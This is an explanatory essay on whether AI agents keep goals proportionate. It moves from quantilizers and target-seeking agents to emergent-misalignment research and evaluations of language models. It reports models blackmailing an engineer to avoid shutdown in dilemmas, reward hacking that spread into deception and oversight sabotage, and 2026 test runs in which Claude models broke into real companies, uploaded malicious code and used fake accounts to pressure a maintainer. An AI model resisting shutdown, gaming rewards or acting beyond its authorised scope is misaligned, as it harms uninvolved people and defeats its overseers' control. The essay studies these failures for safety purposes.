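Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee about overall performance also requires a limit on how much good an action's unmeasured effects can do. Suppose one manager in ten blocks the fire exits with boxes, which does 100 units of harm, and another one in ten mends the sprinklers, which does 100 units of good. The score leaves out both effects, and they average to zero, so the managers look safe. But if those who block the exits have the fullest shelves, the quantilizer copies them every time. It then does 100 units of harm, ten times the managers' average of 10, which is still within the limit on harm. A company that looked only at the overall average would have had no warning.

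*When to use quantilization* concludes that if unmeasured effects can be extremely good or extremely bad, as they can for an AI free to act in the world, only plain imitation of people comes with any guarantee. Quantilizers suit narrower tasks, where doing a little better than a person is enough and people have revealed everything important through either the score or their own behaviour.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small problems in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but scored points for being further to the right, so an ordinary optimiser parked on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but scored points for leaning, so the optimiser leaned over and fell. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between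 two bumpers. The quantilizers learned each task from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts and beat the optimiser on all three.

Quantilizers did less well against a program that simply copied people. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the copier at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than it at driving and at pinball, the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee. These were toy problems, and the quantilizers only approximated the ideal method, so the results are modest evidence that the idea is useful and no evidence about powerful agents.

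The limit on harm also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual purchases in a row, and a human manager has a one in 100 chance of making each one. The manager would cause the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make each purchase one time in ten, and so cause the disaster one time in 1,000. To avoid this, an agent can treat the whole series of decisions as a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation. The designers would then have to estimate how often people follow each whole course of action, which is much harder than estimating how often they make a single purchase.

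### Agents that aim for a target

Some researchers would drop maximising altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, corrected February 2025) describes agents whose goals are targets, called aspirations. The company might ask for an average of 1,000 boxes, £2,000 in costs and 40 hours of staff time. The agent tries to hit those figures and gains nothing by exceeding them.

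In outline, an agent with a single target first calculates the lowest and highest average results it could achieve from its present position. If the target lies between them, the agent can reach it. It then picks one action that would overshoot the target and one that would undershoot it, and chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average result equal the target. If the target is 1,000 boxes, and one order would bring in 1,060 on average and another 940, the agent can toss a fair coin. After each step, it sets a new target for what remains. With several targets, the achievable combinations form a shape instead of a range. Dima and colleagues approximate this shape with triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents so that the agent can always keep its remaining targets within reach.

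An agent that aims for an average of 1,000 boxes has less reason than a satisficer to turn into a maximiser. A satisficer wants at least 1,000 boxes, so it would still meet its goal as a maximiser. The agent aiming for an average would miss its target if it became a maximiser and made a billion. It also has many ways to hit the target, so designers can add safety rules to choose among them, such as favouring actions that change little.

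However, an agent can meet a target on average even if every possible outcome misses it. It could average 1,000 boxes by flipping a coin between none and 2,000. Heitzig's group gives a more alarming example, in which an agent restores the average global temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The safety rules have to exclude such plans, but simple rules don't always do what their designers expect. In one of the group's toy problems, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could pick up to six a day. A rule meant to prevent extreme actions led it to pick six on each of the first two days. A similar rule led it to wait four days and then pick six on each of the last two.

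Aiming for an exact probability would also be odd. If the company asked for a 99% chance of a full stock, an agent that could manage 99.9% would sometimes have to fail on purpose. A range, such as 95% to 99.9%, mostly avoids this, and the group has extended its method to ranges. The remaining problems are mostly practical. The guarantee depends on the agent correctly predicting the results of its actions, and the group wants engineers to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from whatever the machine learns. Large neural networks don't have such a separate part, so it isn't clear how to apply the method to them.

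### A machine that isn't sure what it is for

Russell would let the machine go on optimising but leave it uncertain about its objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what these are and learn about them from what people do. It would then treat an instruction as evidence of what somebody wants, not a complete account. If the directors told the warehouse agent to keep 1,000 boxes, it would infer that they want paperclips in stock, but it would also think it quite likely that they have other preferences they didn't mention, such as not having gunmen in the warehouse.

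This gives the agent a reason to ask. Suppose an action is worth +50 to the directors with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. If the agent first asks a director who knows whether the action is good, it acts only when it is and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 0, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

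| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 45 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to accept correction. If a director tells it to stop, the instruction is evidence that the action was one of the bad ones, so the agent does better by stopping. The agent needs only to suspect that someone might object, even if nobody has forbidden armed guards in advance or worked out how much they would harm people.

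Asking can be the better choice even if the director sometimes makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 24 = 19.2, compared with 6 for acting alone. The agent would do better by acting alone only if she were wrong more than about 44% of the time.

But as the table shows, the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it disappears when the agent is certain. This is harmless if the agent is right. If the director's time is worth 1, the agent will stop asking once it is a little over 98% sure, and a good human assistant might do the same. The danger is unjustified confidence. Suppose the agent believes the action is 99% likely to be good, but in such cases the action is good only 60% of the time. The agent acts without asking and gets 6 on average, when asking would have got it 29 after subtracting the value of the director's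 time.

An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong things. It may be unsure whether the directors want 1,000 boxes or 2,000, but never consider that they might care about the staff's sore throats. Once it asks and learns that the number is 1,000, it is certain of its objective and becomes an ordinary maximiser again, so a second count is again worth 0.0009. To prevent this, its designers have to make sure that the possibilities it considers include, at least roughly, whatever people really value, and that it doesn't rule them out too soon. They don't have to specify how much each of these things matters.

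## Does training for ability also instil judgement?

Russell's proposal works only if the machine considers, at least roughly, everything people value. A machine that learns from people might pick up many of their values along with their knowledge, without extra work by its designers. Whatever goals a present-day language model has come from its training, not from a final goal written in by its developers. According to the orthogonality thesis, ability and values can vary independently, but the thesis doesn't establish how often they do in systems trained this way.

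### Where values could enter

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict human writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each prediction, a program adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model to make the correct token slightly more probable. To predict what people write about warehouses, the model has to learn what paperclips cost and what makes a manager furious. It doesn't need to share the manager's feelings to do this, since it learns to predict what thieves say in the same way.

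Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. They also have it write its own answers and reward the better ones, which is called reinforcement learning. The reward may come from people's ratings, from a second model that imitates those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Values enter here through what the raters approve of and what the checks measure. The warehouse agent, for example, might be rewarded for a high reading on the stock counter.

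It may help that a language model already has concepts such as honesty and harmlessness when developers begin to shape its conduct. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't aim human motives at spreading our genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. He thinks having the concepts first makes them more likely to structure a model's motives, though he accepts that a model could understand them and not be moved by them.

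### Reasons to expect them together

The connection is closer if, as Railton suggests, sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations develop together. In a passage quoted by Dung, Railton says that concern for others could then be a feature of generally intelligent machines "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton can accept the orthogonality thesis, because he is describing what would happen by default and doesn't rule out an immoral superintelligence, but if he is right, few such machines would ever exist.

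This argument, like Mitchell's that intelligence comes as a whole, relies heavily on the human case. A child who hits her brother learns from a single event that he cries, that he hits back and that her parents are upset. A language model mostly reads about such events instead of taking part in them. The two kinds of learning might still depend on each other in a model, but we can't learn from studies of psychopaths whether they do.

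Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an agent needs a sense of what is relevant before it starts to plan, and that this sense comes from values. Any agent in the real world, including a machine, has far too many possible plans to examine them all. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. In animals, the sense of relevance evolved together with perception and reasoning. Language models acquire it from human writing, which reflects people's values as well as their knowledge.

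Heylighen asks us to imagine telling a language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. Its answer would cover machinery and materials, perhaps even new molecular techniques, but would never include feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. He puts the probability at zero. He adds that forcing the model to serve a single utility function would make it less intelligent, because it would lose the learned values that keep its search manageable.

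Heylighen is probably right that an agent needs some values to plan, but they needn't be ours. A chess program narrows its search using learned estimates of which moves are promising, and those estimates have no ethical content. His example also involves a model that answers a request for a plan as people usually would. Further training can change what the model rates as plausible, so putting the probability at zero seems much too confident.

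Efficiency gives another reason to doubt that goals and abilities will stay separate. The small planner that could want either full or empty shelves works out every choice from scratch. Beren Millidge argues in *orthogonality is expensive* that planning at every step takes a great deal of computing, so developers usually let training turn the results of planning into something like habits. A warehouse agent built this way might reorder whenever a shelf looked thin, without calculating anything. It would use little computing, but if the company told it to empty the warehouse, it would tend to keep reordering out of habit.

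Millidge's argument is only about switching goals while a system runs. It gives no reason to expect the built-in goal to be good, since an agent could just as easily acquire efficient habits for hoarding paperclips. If the argument is right, designers may also find it harder to correct a goal spread through thousands of habits than one stored in a single place.

### The case from reinforcement learning

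In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) objects to treating minds as reward maximisers. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account, in which an intelligent system organises itself and outgrows its earlier aims as it interacts with a changing environment. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky present the dangers of one way of building AI as dangers of AI in general.

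Developers still use rewards, which makes that less reassuring. Dung argues that reinforcement learning comes close to putting the orthogonality thesis into practice, because developers can train a system to become excellent at obtaining almost any reward they specify. The system must receive the reward often enough to learn from it, but the reward needn't be sensible. Some programs trained on the score in a video game have learned to go round in circles for ever, collecting points and ignoring the rest of the game. Becoming very good at scoring didn't give them a better idea of what the game was for.

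Dung leaves open whether this extends to the broad abilities a superintelligence would need. Perhaps only certain rewards can teach a system to handle a wide range of real tasks, in which case its abilities would limit what its goals could be. That limit is less likely to protect us with language models, which get most of their breadth from pretraining. A developer can take a model that already knows about suppliers, inspectors and contracts and reward it for something narrow. But the model also has whatever values it absorbed from human writing, and the narrow reward may or may not displace them. Researchers have begun to test this by deliberately training models to do one bad thing.

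### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When told that someone needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice might suggest robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or printing counterfeit notes. Only wrong answers caused this kind of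 change, and they did so in every field. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each answer received only a single number as feedback, which carries far less information than a written example, so the model was probably drawing on something it had already learned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. The researchers also separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, patterns that tend to accompany particular subjects or styles. Strengthening one they labelled a "toxic persona" made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

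In learning to give bad advice about cars, the models seem to have become more like the sort of character who would give it, and who would also recommend robbing banks. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of such characters in four open models. It traced the relevant features to a sample of one million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Authors write convincing villains, and a model that can predict them has learned how to be one. This counts against Heylighen's assumption that a model absorbs decent values because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable.

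Other teams have measured how often these models give misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates on unrelated prompts of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after bad sports advice and 34.5% after bad financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a version of Meta's Llama on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to 40.7%. So most answers stayed acceptable even when researchers were trying to corrupt the models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted which questions would be affected.

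These experiments support part of what Mitchell and Railton believe. Values do seem to be linked, so that carelessness about someone's brakes goes with indifference to the law. But this link doesn't extend to ability, since the corrupted models could still write coherent and inventive answers. After the training on insecure code, only about 200 harmless examples were needed to remove the misalignment. If good character were an essential part of a model's intelligence, developers shouldn't be able to remove and restore it so easily.

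The warehouse company probably won't train its agent on deliberately bad advice, but it could easily reward cheating by accident. If the agent learns to raise the reading on the stock counter without buying stock, it is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues found that training on reward hacking in real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned on other tests at about the time they learned to hack, while models that never learned to hack did not.

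*Shallow Beliefs* tested two remedies. One was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, so that it could hack without seeing itself as a cheat. This kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never hacked. The other was to train the model beforehand on documents stating that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to assert this and defended it in debate, but misalignment still spread when it learned to hack. A model's stated beliefs about its conduct may therefore have little influence on how training changes it.

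### Do abler models have more coherent goals?

Although language models move easily from one character to another, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the models have goals of their own, and that these goals are more coherent in larger models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, varying the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

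They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* of 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

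This fit improved as models grew. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, greater ability makes a model's preferences more consistent but not morally better. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. They were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, though the researchers note that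 this doesn't show that present models resist being changed.

A set of answers can look coherent without reflecting coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers saving 10 warehouse jobs to planting a park, for example, should also prefer saving 20 jobs to planting the park. The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model was at least as likely to choose an outcome after each step up in desirability.

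| Model | Consistent at every step, answering at once | Consistent at every step, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues chose this test partly because it is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Every model did better with time to reason, so deliberation may do more than size to make a model's preferences consistent.

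Preferences also matter less if they don't affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, which predicted about 94% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, the sponsor promised to fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

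The models could have tried harder. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models wrote worse when offered a plainly harmful prize than when offered none, so some of their values did affect their work. But the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are evidence about what models say when asked to choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the preferences they stated. The warehouse company would learn more about its agent by checking what it buys than by asking its opinion of armed guards.

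### Teaching the reasons

Developers can try to teach a model good values rather than wait to see which ones it picks up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested several ways of doing this. In earlier experiments, models from several companies had sometimes chosen serious wrongdoing in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations in which it could only talk. Given tools and a dramatic situation, Claude seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a story. It behaved even worse when the story gave the AI a different name.

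Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples, then measured each copy's average rate of misbehaviour across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Claude does the right thing in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude does the right thing and gives good ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
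| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set of examples had surprisingly little effect, given that it showed Claude resisting almost exactly the temptations in the test. Adding the reasons made far more difference. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with a small fraction of the text, even though Claude was only discussing someone else's problem. Revising the advice also mattered a great deal. A Claude model had edited every piece to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of wrongdoing rose to 19%.

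The advice also did more to improve Claude's conduct outside the test. Training directly on similar dilemmas lowered the score on those dilemmas but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a warehouse agent trained never to hire armed guards might pass every test about guards but still go too far in other ways, such as buying the factory.

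In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is the reverse of what Vetter and colleagues found. If a model learns how an AI behaves partly from fictional villains, stories about well-behaved AIs can apparently teach it to behave differently.

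After Claude is trained on the advice, its written reasoning in one dilemma shows something close to a sense of proportion about means. Claude considers blackmailing the engineer, spreading gossip about him, raising concerns with management and accepting the decision to shut it down. It rejects the gossip as irrelevant to that decision and notes that the company has followed a proper process. It then accepts the shutdown, even though it will fail at the goal it was given.

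But these tests cover particular dilemmas, mostly on Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that.

Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can affect a model's whole character, yet training on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation barely affects its response to temptation. This may be because a helpful assistant rarely writes sabotaged code, so the model can infer much about the character of whoever wrote it. Almost anyone might decline to blackmail an engineer, for all sorts of reasons, so the model can infer little from examples of refusal unless they include the reason.

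### What developers write down

The largest developers now publish documents that say how their models should behave, and these are one source of reasons and examples. They deal with proportion differently. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement, though it does say that Claude should report that it can't do a task as specified rather than get round a safeguard. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a set of working rules. It tells a model to keep within an agreed scope, which sets out what smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects it may cause (such as spending money), and when it should stop and ask.

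Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, *THE Journal* reported. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Suppose the warehouse agent may spend up to £5,000 without approval, and the stock will run short on Friday unless it spends £5,400. It could get round the limit by placing two orders of £2,700. All three documents imply that it should instead ask for approval and, if nobody answers, let the stock run short. This standard makes failure acceptable, which should reassure people who fear that a machine would do anything to reach its goal.

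Suppose the agent can hire armed guards for £4,900. This is within the spending limit, so a rule against working around the rules doesn't help. A rule about side effects does better, because it covers frightening the staff, but the agent still has to recognise that this matters more than slightly reducing the risk of theft. Anthropic's approach handles this case most naturally if the training has worked, but offers the least protection if it hasn't. Nobody can write a rule for every disproportionate purchase, so any developer will need to rely on the agent's judgement to some extent.

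### How good does the judgement have to be?

If training gives a model values that are only roughly right, its developers need to know how much the errors matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think even small errors could be fatal, because a superintelligence would push slightly wrong values to extremes. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts this for an AI that pursues its own long-term vision of how the world should be. He argues that developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option that involves seizing power or resisting correction. He thinks such an AI could have quite flawed values and still be safe.

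Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about what one does. Someone who wants as few lies as possible might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. Someone who refuses to lie will not tell it, even if she knows that her honesty will lead her to tell five lies later. He wants an AI to treat instructions in the second way. It would consider whether an action follows its instructions, and wouldn't resist shutdown just so that it could follow more instructions later.

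Suppose the warehouse agent could protect its stock by seizing the building next door. Seizing it would add 2 points towards the agent's goal, but the agent's aversion to taking other people's property counts 50 points against doing so. If training left that aversion 40% too weak, it would still count 30 points, and the agent would leave the building alone. A maximiser whose designers left the neighbours' interests out of its goal has nothing to weigh against the seizure, and will take the building for any gain.

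Developers can make an AI less likely to try to seize power by making it less ambitious. Carlsmith points out that companies want AIs that plan over months or years, and have little commercial reason to build one that cares about all the galaxies for all time. Developers can also limit what the AI can do, so that an attempt to seize power would be difficult and likely to fail. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from an AI that sees some advantage in taking over to one that tries to, because they picture an AI so powerful that it would have almost nothing to lose by trying.

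Some people doubt that a very capable AI would keep a simple refusal to do certain things, because such an agent doesn't maximise one fixed utility function over time and others might exploit it. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at each choice, even if it cares now about not lying now, and later about not lying then. Any losses from exploitation might also be small, and he remarks that charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to human success than immunity to clever bets. So even if more capable models become more coherent, as *Utility Engineering* suggests, they needn't lose their scruples.

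Carlsmith takes another objection more seriously. People will want some AIs to pursue difficult long-term results, and every scruple makes those results harder to achieve. An agent that is good at getting round obstacles may also get round its own scruples. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. If the warehouse agent has learned only that it mustn't hire armed guards, it may hire loss-prevention consultants who carry guns. An agent that had learned why the guards were excessive would be more likely to see that the consultants were too, provided it cared about the reason and hadn't merely learned to recite it.

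## Do present AI systems stop when they should?

One way to test whether an agent can stop is to have it keep a quantity within bounds for a while. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both far behind the best models of late 2026. Each model attempted each of four tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model read a few numbers describing its situation, decided how much to consume or harvest, and received a score.

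### Keeping a quantity within bounds

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models largely managed this. A harder version had two independent quantities, each with its own target, and overshooting a target lowered the score just as undershooting did. Both models often began well, then drove one quantity far beyond its target and neglected the other.

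These are some of the steps from one of GPT-4o mini's runs:

| Step | Amount of A consumed | Amount of B consumed | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 98 | 0 | 320 | 0 | 10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

At step 99, A was 6 below its target, and at the next step the model consumed exactly 6 of it. The model could clearly still act on a target, though it had overshot the other one by nearly 11,000. A warehouse agent with this fault might keep exactly the right stock of staples while ordering five more boxes of paperclips each day than the day before.

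In another task, the model divided its effort between two harvests. Each extra unit of either harvest was worth less than the last, so a balanced mixture scored best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose ten units of one harvest and none of the other from step 11 until the end. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, but not in every run. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with five units of each, then cut the first harvest one unit at a time to none and never went back.

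Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising because they learned in training that more is usually better, or they may struggle to keep track of two aims at once. They may also imitate how people in their training text behave when tired or bored. A later version of *BioBlue* favours the hypothesis that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions and attend less to the instructions.

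The runs above fit that last idea well, because almost any reader would continue the lists 15, 20, 25 and 5, 4, 3, 2 in the same way. A model can count in fives without aiming for more of anything. But copying alone doesn't explain why the models coped with a single quantity, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave that question open.

The last of the four steps in common sense probably failed here. The models understood the targets and often judged the amounts correctly for dozens of steps before they stopped acting on that judgement. But these models are small, so "plain error" may describe the failure equally well. The paper gives examples of failures but no overall rate, so it is better evidence that such drift happens than of how often it happens.

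More recent agents have a related weakness. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to pursue something else. Recent models held to the goal well. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it.

### Working on after the answer

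Models that reason in writing before they answer have to determine when they have reasoned enough. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had such models attempt the same science questions and programming tasks many times, then split the attempts at each one into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

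So the extra work achieved very little, but this doesn't show that the models had found the answer and then failed to stop. A model may write more because it is confused, just as a person may keep redoing a sum because they have good reason to doubt it. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger budget for reasoning improved their results and made most of the models slightly more consistent. If these models have a fault, it is that they misjudge when more thought is worthwhile.

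Teams of agents provide the clearest case of undoing a good answer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which some agents search for an answer and another verifies it. The verifier repeatedly rejects answers the searchers have already delivered, and the resulting revisions can turn a success into a failure.

This resembles the maximiser that counts its paperclips for ever, but the cause is more ordinary. Each agent does one part of the task, and the verifier's part is to find fault. It may do exactly as instructed without ever considering whether another check would serve the purpose of the whole task. A company that used one agent to manage its stock and another to audit it could have the same problem, and should probably blame how it divided the work before blaming either agent's values.

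### Four break-ins

A model that thinks for too long mostly wastes money. More seriously, in 2026 several models taking tests of their hacking ability went outside the test and attacked real people and companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers seven test runs of four of its Claude models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network and was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking in its released models, as is usual in such tests. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

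Anthropic found two faults, to varying degrees. In what it calls biased reasoning, a model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other fault is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. But the models went wrong at different points.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's systems from the test network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It had mainly misunderstood what it was allowed to do, though a careful person would have checked before breaking in.

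An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and implausibly decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. When it eventually saw its mistake, it stopped attacking at once. In most of the reruns it carried on attacking, so Anthropic thinks the restraint in the original run may have been luck.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. At some point the model apparently judged that it should stop, but the test gave it no way to do so. The test was partly at fault, but the lack of a way to quit didn't require the model to break into other systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

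Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install code from, then used login details from one of the systems that had installed it. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make this less believable, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

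Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. In one follow-up test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise real systems from the evidence, but was worse at doing so when it had a task to finish.

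### The AISI replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, during tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Other models did so too. AISI's incident report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts.

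In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

To find out why the model had done this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without the internet, using a second program to generate realistic responses. An agent on a long job periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from when it was about to submit the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

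With about four of these statements in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 in place, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25.

None of the 16 statements about who might get hurt stopped the attack, but an order stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. If the warehouse agent behaved the same way, it would probably send the armed guards home when the directors told it to, but not when it learned that the staff were terrified. The problem seems to be that the model didn't care about the harm, since it understood the situation and judged the attack harmful, at least when someone asked.

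But the model may not have made this judgement while it was working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replayed runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question about harm makes a model consider it, but a difficult technical task may not. If so, some of these failures occurred because the model never considered whether its means were proportionate. This would be easier to fix than indifference, though the effect on the people harmed would be the same.

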